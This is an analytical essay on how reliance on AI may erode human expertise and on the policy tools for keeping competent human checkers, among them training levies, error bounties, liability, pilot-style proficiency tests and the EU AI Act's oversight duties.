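The clearest evidence that design matters comes from schools. Tsipursky describes a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot that could give answers, some with an AI tutor designed to guide them through a problem, and some without AI.

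| | Practice score compared with no AI | Later exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | no significant difference |

The guided tutor avoided the harm, but its users did not do significantly better on the exam than students who had never used AI. A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both tools highly successful. The experiment covered particular mathematics topics and an earlier generation of AI, so the 17% figure may not hold for other subjects or today's tutors.

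Research on students has had mixed results. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent large field studies tended to find that students performed better while they could use AI, for example in homework, and worse once it was taken away, as in closed-book exams. But a study that used records from a large American university to compare courses exposed to AI with courses that were not found that ChatGPT's arrival had no significant effect on grades.

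Design can improve learning as well as prevent harm. In another study that Kewenig and colleagues cite, structuring how people worked with an AI improved their learning without taking the AI away.

They still consider it too early to judge AI's overall effect on learning, because the studies used very different methods and the published results may not be representative. Most of the evidence also comes from education, so it does not show whether professionals keep the ability to catch an AI's mistakes.

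### Making people think first

Some designers ask users to think before the AI does any work. Kewenig and colleagues had 297 workers write two short professional documents with AI. For the first document, half used a version that made them state their goals and break the task into parts before the AI produced a draft.

Those workers wrote better documents. They also did better on the second document, when everyone used the ordinary version, apparently because they had learned to give the AI clearer instructions. There was some evidence that, three days later, they remembered more of what they had written about.

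This is encouraging, but the workers could use AI for both documents, so the experiment shows only that they got better at directing it. The experiment didn't test whether they could have written or checked the documents without AI. The researchers, who all work for Microsoft, had not registered their analysis in advance.

Kewenig and colleagues also cite a study in which students had to think of ideas before consulting a chatbot. This brought no immediate benefit, but these students improved most on a later task without AI. In another study they cite, people practised writing job application letters with an AI that showed them good examples. They made less effort during practice but later wrote better letters unaided than people who had received feedback from human editors. Designers therefore need not always aim to increase effort. A good example can teach more than a long struggle, at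 least for a skill such as writing, where people can see why the example is good.

### Why would a provider sell a tool that teaches?

The workers who had to think before getting the AI's help did better work, but they rated the AI as less helpful and more demanding. A company that relied on users' ratings would probably remove this requirement.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that developers train their models largely on users' immediate preferences, such as which of two answers they like better. This rewards answers that save effort and make users feel capable, whether or not their abilities improve. Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, argue that developers should also train models on longer-term effects. That would require following users for months and testing them without AI, which costs far more than asking which answer they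 prefer.

Better measurement would help users who underestimate what they could learn, but it would not give them a reason to weigh the benefits to other people. Suppose a tool that only gives answers is worth 10 to a user. A tool that teaches is worth 7 to her today, plus 2 in later skill, plus 4 to other people who benefit from that skill. The teaching tool is worth 13 in total but only 9 to her, so she chooses the tool that gives answers even if she knows these figures. A provider who offered only the teaching tool would lose her to a competitor.

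AI providers have more reason to encourage exploration than to teach. Their product improves when it finds a better repair, but a mechanic who learns to diagnose faults unaided may need it less. The most likely buyers of a teaching tool are those who benefit from the skills its users gain, such as schools, or employers who expect to keep their trainees for many years. These buyers would also have to make sure that students and trainees use the tool, since they could easily turn to one that just gives them answers.

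## How could independent experts be paid for or required?

Few buyers have much reason to pay for skills that mostly benefit others. Governments, courts and professional bodies can pay for expertise themselves, require it, or charge users for the harm that AI errors do to other people. These methods solve different problems. Subsidised training does not help if hospitals keep their experts' warnings to themselves, and a hospital that must pay for its AI's errors still has no reason to train radiologists for other hospitals.

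Murray reports that Catalini would rather change firms' incentives than slow AI development. Catalini doubts that governments could limit AI to assisting people, because competition gives firms too much reason to automate.

### Paying for what experts find

In the example of the ten clinics, an expert costs 10 and is worth 4 to her own clinic and 9 to the others combined. Suppose a public body pays each clinic 9 for its expert's warnings. The expert is then worth 13 to her clinic, so the clinic hires her. If the clinics fund the scheme with a tax of 9 each, each ends up with 3, the same as if they had all agreed to cooperate.

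The payment should match the benefit to others, not the clinic's shortfall of 6. If there were only five clinics, the other four would gain 4 in total, and an expert would be worth 8 to the group. With a payment of 4, the post would rightly stay unfilled. With a payment of 6, every clinic would hire an expert, at a loss to the group. The public body therefore needs at least a rough estimate of what a warning is worth to the people who receive it.

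A funder of independent experts needs to know whether their warnings are true. If it paid clinics just for employing an expert, they could collect the money for people who pose as experts and approve everything the AI produces. It could instead pay for each confirmed AI error, as many software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws. If it paid only the first person to report each error, it wouldn't pay twice for the same warning.

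Plausible AI-written reports could overwhelm such a scheme. If one report in 50 identifies a real error and an expert needs an hour to assess each report, every confirmed error takes 50 hours of the expertise that the scheme is meant to protect. The public body could ask for a deposit with each report and return it if the error is confirmed. Because the scheme would pay only for finding errors, routine checks of random samples to show whether a system is reliable would need separate grants.

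Public knowledge sites are harder to support. A grant can keep Stack Overflow's archive online, but programmers stopped posting there largely because they now ask AI privately. The site's contributors answered for free, so money may not bring them back, and paying for each answer would attract people who paste in AI text.

AI companies could offer users a button that publishes a solved problem, with its date and software version, once the user confirms the solution works. Public money could then pay for experienced people to correct and update these entries. Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat reliable records of what turned out to be correct as a public good. AI companies might reasonably pay part of the cost, because they train their systems on such records.

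### Paying for training

In the earlier law firm example, AI had taken over so much routine work that the firm would lose 35 by training a beginner and could expect to recover only 15. Training her would still produce a total gain of 65. A subsidy of slightly more than 20 would change the firm's decision.

A levy on every employer in the profession could pay for this. If there were ten experienced lawyers for every trainee, a levy of 2 per experienced lawyer would raise 20 for each trainee. Firms that train would get the money back, and firms that hire lawyers trained elsewhere would help pay for that training. Some of the money would go to firms for trainees they would have taken on anyway. If that were true of half the trainees, each additional trainee would cost the scheme 40, which is less than the gain of 65.

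Britain's apprenticeship levy shows how such a scheme can fail to help beginners. Since April 2017, large employers have paid 0.5% of their wage bill above £3 million, and employers in England can spend the money on approved apprenticeships. According to Department for Education statistics, apprenticeship starts in England fell from about 495,000 in 2016–17 to about 376,000 in 2017–18, while starts on higher-level apprenticeships rose. The government changed other funding and training rules at about the same time, so the levy may not have caused the whole fall, but it clearly did not guarantee more places for beginners.

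A scheme can also fill training places without producing experts. In the main version of Catrinescu's simulation, juniors who hand much of their work to AI become seniors at 36% of the earlier rate. If the trainee lawyer learned only 36% as much, the total gain from training her would fall from 65 to about 1. The levy should therefore pay at least part of the subsidy only when a trainee passes a test without AI. Brookings looks to policymakers, industry associations and bodies that award qualifications for a solution, and the associations and awarding bodies are well placed to run such a test.

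Firms can also use contracts that require trainees to repay part of their training cost if they leave early. If half of the trainee lawyers leave, the firm breaks even when each one who leaves repays 40. A trainee who repays 40 but earns 70 more over her career is still better off by 30. This requires no public money, and the regulator mainly has to make sure that firms do not charge more than the training cost.

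In *Training Contracts, Employee Turnover, and the Returns from Firm-Sponsored General Training*, Hoffman and Burks (2017) studied such contracts at a large American trucking firm. The contracts reduced the number of drivers who quit and made training more profitable, but Hoffman and Burks estimate that they also left drivers worse off. The contracts could do further harm where AI is eroding skill. In Caosun and Aral's example, an engineer can protect her skill by leaving a firm that lets it fade, which would be harder if she owed the firm a year's salary.

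### What airlines do about manual flying

Airlines have decades of experience with experts who mostly watch a machine. Pilots usually fly by hand only during takeoff and landing. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by the US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, cites senior officials' estimate that pilots use automation 90% of the time, though nobody had industry-wide data to confirm it.

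American airline pilots must practise flying by hand in a simulator. eCFR's *Pilots*, a section of the US aviation regulations, lists the exercises. Every 24 months, they must practise slow flight, an instrument departure and arrival, flying without reliable airspeed readings, and recovery from a stall or a dangerous loss of control. Every 36 months, they must practise recovering from a bounced landing. Airlines have had to include these exercises in their training programmes since 2019.

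The FAA's advice on manual flying during ordinary flights is not binding. *Flightpath Management* (2022) encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival, and to leave the decision to the captain. The FAA advises against quotas, such as 10 hours of manual flying a month, unless an airline has scientific evidence for them.

The evidence that practice matters is fairly good. *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports on 126 randomly selected airline pilots who flew an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but this result makes it hard to argue that long experience protects an unused skill.

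However, automation may weaken pilots' mental skills more than their handling of the aircraft. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) describes a study led by Stephen Casner of NASA in which pilots had trouble keeping track of their position without a map display. The FAA likewise links manual-flying errors in unusual situations to weak cognitive skills. A rule that only required pilots to handle the controls could therefore miss the skills they most need to practise.

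There is much less evidence that regulators' requests change what pilots do. In 2013, the FAA asked airlines to encourage manual flying. Three years later, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not know whether pilots were flying by hand any more often. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. One of these allowed it mainly in "low-threat" environments, where its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew.

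Pilots can also avoid practice during a test. One examiner told the auditors that most pilots switch on the autopilot as soon as they can, to reduce the risk of a mistake. Airlines can't rely on pilots' own impressions either. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The pilots' average scores on manual manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2, below the 4 required by the FAA's standard. The audit was completed before the simulator exercises became compulsory, so it does not show whether those exercises work.

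Predictable exercises may also teach less than they seem to. In a 2013 NASA study that the auditors describe, pilots faced some emergencies in the form used in training and others without warning. The researchers concluded that responses learned in training may not carry over to real flights. The FAA now recommends surprise exercises, such as having pilots fly a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out without their usual guidance.

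### Testing people who check AI

Airlines' experience with monitoring is even more relevant to AI than their experience with manual flying. A pilot usually knows when the autopilot has disconnected. But when an AI overlooks a tumour, the radiologist gets no alarm and has to notice the error herself, just as a pilot has to notice that the autopilot is following the wrong path.

The auditors cite a 1994 review of 37 airline accidents, which found monitoring errors in 31. Yet only five of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors examined specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess it beyond listening for the announcements pilots make to each other. Industry experts suggested testing whether pilots notice a changed autopilot setting or a departure from the planned path. When the auditors recommended measurable standards, the FAA agreed to define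 pilots' monitoring duties but refused to base training on such measurements.

The test of known AI errors described earlier would measure monitoring directly. For colonoscopy, a medical board could show doctors recordings in which the AI had failed to mark some growths. A separate exercise without AI would show whether they could still find growths by themselves. Spending two days on this every two years would take up less than 0.5% of each doctor's working time. Employers could pay for that time, and licence fees could pay for the test.

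The test would also help hospitals tell experts from imitators, and would give beginners a credential they could not get by copying AI. To keep it useful, the board would have to change the cases often and include errors doctors did not expect. A strict pass mark could do harm if it removed specialists from a field already short of them. It would be safer to use the first few rounds only to measure skill and find who needs more practice, and to set a pass mark later.

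Practising without AI is riskier with real patients, because a doctor may do worse without it. Doctors can avoid much of this risk by recording their own judgement before they see the AI's. A board that instead required them to treat a fixed share of patients without AI would need good evidence that the practice was worth the extra errors, much as an airline needs evidence for a quota of manual flying.

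### Making users pay for AI's errors

Liability targets a different problem, which is that the user of an AI bears only part of the loss from its errors. In the earlier example, the AI is wrong once in 200 cases and a checker catches 60% of errors. Each error costs the user $5,000 and other people $45,000. A $40 check is therefore worth $15 to the user but $150 to society.

If the law makes the user compensate everyone harmed, the user bears the whole $50,000 loss, and a check is worth $150 to them as well as to society. This gives them a reason to check without a regulator telling them which cases to look at. If the AI improves until it is wrong only once in 2,000 cases, a check is worth $15 to the user and to society, and the user rightly stops checking. Courts need to know the size of the loss and who caused it, but not the cost of a check or the AI's error rate.

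In practice, users rarely bear the full loss.

| Situation | Loss to the user from each error | Worth of a check to the user |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | $5,000 | $15 |
| All victims win full compensation | $50,000 | $150 |
| One victim in ten wins full compensation | $9,500 on average | $28.50 |
| Insurance pays all compensation, at a fixed premium | $5,000 | $15 |
| Insurance lowers the premium by the full amount that checking saves | $50,000 in effect | $150 |

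The user will spend $40 on a check only if nearly one victim in five wins compensation. Many victims may never learn that an AI was involved or that it made a mistake. An applicant whom a bank wrongly rejects, for example, does not know that she would have repaid the loan. Courts could award higher damages to the few who win, but if those damages were too high, users would pay for checks that cost more than they were worth.

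Limited assets weaken a company's incentive to check an AI's work most when the AI makes the same error many times. Suppose a company has assets of $10 million, and its AI has a fault that would cause 1,000 errors, costing other people $45 million. Checking would prevent 600 of the errors, but claims for the rest would still come to $18 million. The company would go bankrupt either way, so it gains nothing by checking. Compulsory insurance would make money available for victims and give the insurer, which has more to lose, a reason to prevent the errors.

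An insurer that can see whether its customers check the AI's work can restore their incentive to do so. It also benefits when one customer's warning prevents errors at another, so an insurer that covered all ten clinics would have much the same reason to employ an expert as a single owner would. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to earn money by guaranteeing the results of AI work and covering the losses when it fails. To price these guarantees sensibly, the companies would need people who can judge how often the AI is wrong. However, competition between insurers could weaken their reason to share what those people learn.

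Liability may not produce enough new experts. It should raise the pay of skilled checkers by making them more valuable, which gives people more reason to learn. But a beginner who cannot borrow against that future pay may still be unable to afford her training, and a firm may still be reluctant to pay for it because she might leave. Rules about fault could also discourage experts from overruling the AI. If courts treated following the AI as the normal standard of care, a doctor who overruled it would risk personal liability, even when she had good reason to think it was wrong.

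### The European duty to have a human overseer

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop the system safely. The current text is in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

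Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

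The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties without changing them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. Systems already on the market on the new dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore use an older diagnostic system for years without coming under these duties.

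The same regulation weakened a separate duty to teach staff about AI. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support it, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. EU legislators wanted to reduce the burden, especially on smaller firms. Meeting this duty never showed that staff had professional skill, since a person can understand how AI systems work without being able to read a scan.

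The oversight duty creates posts for competent people but does not train anyone to fill them. If a country has 100 such posts and 60 qualified candidates, employers must leave 40 posts empty, stop using the AI, or appoint people who only look qualified. Higher pay may attract more trainees, but they could need ten years to become experts. The Act does not define how well an overseer must perform, and when the AI is usually right, an employer may find it hard to tell a good overseer from an unqualified one.

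Even a competent overseer may lose skill if she rarely sees an error, and she may also lack time. If she has to review 400 decisions in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each.

The European Commission has to publish guidelines on how to apply both articles. These could recommend that employers limit overseers' workload and regularly test whether they catch known errors. The duty would then come much closer to requiring the skill it depends on. The guidelines should also let employers send overseers only the cases where human review improves the result, because adding a person to every decision can make an accurate system worse.

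### Publicly funded checking

A government can also employ experts itself and publish what they find. This works well for errors that affect everyone who uses an AI, such as the fault in reading scans described earlier. No single hospital had enough reason to look for it, but a fee of $400 from each of 1,000 hospitals would pay for the checks.

The EU's AI Office directly supervises certain AI companies. Under the EU's 2026 regulation, it can already demand access to their systems and appoint independent experts and auditors to help monitor them. It must publish its decisions on breaches of the law, but there are limits on how the underlying information can be used and disclosed. A doctor may therefore learn of a fault only if it leads to a published decision. Fines go into the EU's general budget rather than directly funding more checks.

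A government could also place evaluators inside AI companies to find faults before anyone else is exposed to them. But evaluators who looked mainly for dangers in the most advanced models might not notice that one of these models misreads a rare kind of scan, so hospitals would still need specialists who knew the patients and equipment there. The government would also be hiring from the same small pool of experts as everyone else, which could leave fewer people to check AI elsewhere unless it paid for training too.

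A single public body creates a further risk: if everyone relies on its approval, they all share its mistakes, as they would with a single AI. It could reduce this risk by funding several teams that use different methods and publishing their disagreements. It would also have to protect the teams from political pressure and from the companies they evaluate.

### Comparing the instruments

| Instrument | Failure it addresses | What the regulator needs to know | Main risk |
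|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for confirmed errors | Experts gain little from warning others | Whether a report is true and what it is worth | A flood of false reports |
| Support for public knowledge sites | People solve problems in private | Which entries are correct and useful | AI-written filler |
| Training levy and subsidy | Firms lose the people they train | How many experts will be needed, and whether trainees can work unaided | More trainees but few new experts |
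| Repayment contracts | Firms lose the people they train | The true cost of training | Workers who cannot afford to leave |
| Regular practice and tests | Skills fade, and employers cannot see who has them | Which errors matter and what counts as a good score | Preparation for the test only |
| Liability | Users bear only part of the loss from errors | Who caused the harm and how large it was | Victims who cannot prove their case, and users who cannot pay |
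| Duty to have a human overseer | Organisations use AI with nobody responsible for watching it | Whether the overseer can find errors | Approval without real checking |
| Public evaluators | No single user gains enough from looking for shared faults | Which systems and faults to examine | Mistakes that everyone shares |

Regulators can combine these instruments, and some work poorly alone. Liability gives employers a reason to hire good checkers, a test helps employers recognise them, and a levy helps train new ones. But two instruments can pay for the same benefit twice. If insurers already reward clinics for useful warnings, a public payment for the full value of those warnings would lead clinics to hire too many experts.

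### If the fear proves exaggerated

The fear of lost expertise could be wrong if people keep their skills while they use AI, or if AI becomes so reliable that few fields need those skills. Some measures would be worthwhile in either case. If users were liable for the full loss, their incentive to check the AI would fall automatically as it made fewer errors. A scheme that pays for confirmed errors would cost little if there were few to find. Checking a small shared sample would cost each hospital a few hundred dollars and would still provide evidence that users were right to trust the AI.

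Regular tests would also show whether the fear was justified. If doctors' scores stayed high for several rounds, the medical board could test a smaller sample of them less often.

A training levy could be worthwhile even if the fear of losing human expertise proves wrong, provided professions still need experts. Economists had good reasons, long before AI, to think that firms train too few people, so a modest subsidy could still help. But if AI makes those experts unnecessary, the levy will have paid people to spend years learning skills that no employer wants. A government could limit that loss by setting the number of subsidised places each year and favouring training that is useful in several occupations.

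Rules that slow down everyday work would do the most harm if they turned out to be mistakes. Requiring clinicians to handle a quota of cases without AI would expose patients to avoidable errors. Requiring a human overseer for every decision would cost money and might make the decisions worse. Limiting the accuracy of AI advice would deprive everyone of better answers. Regulators should therefore require stronger evidence of lost skill for these rules than for a test or a small fund for reporting errors.
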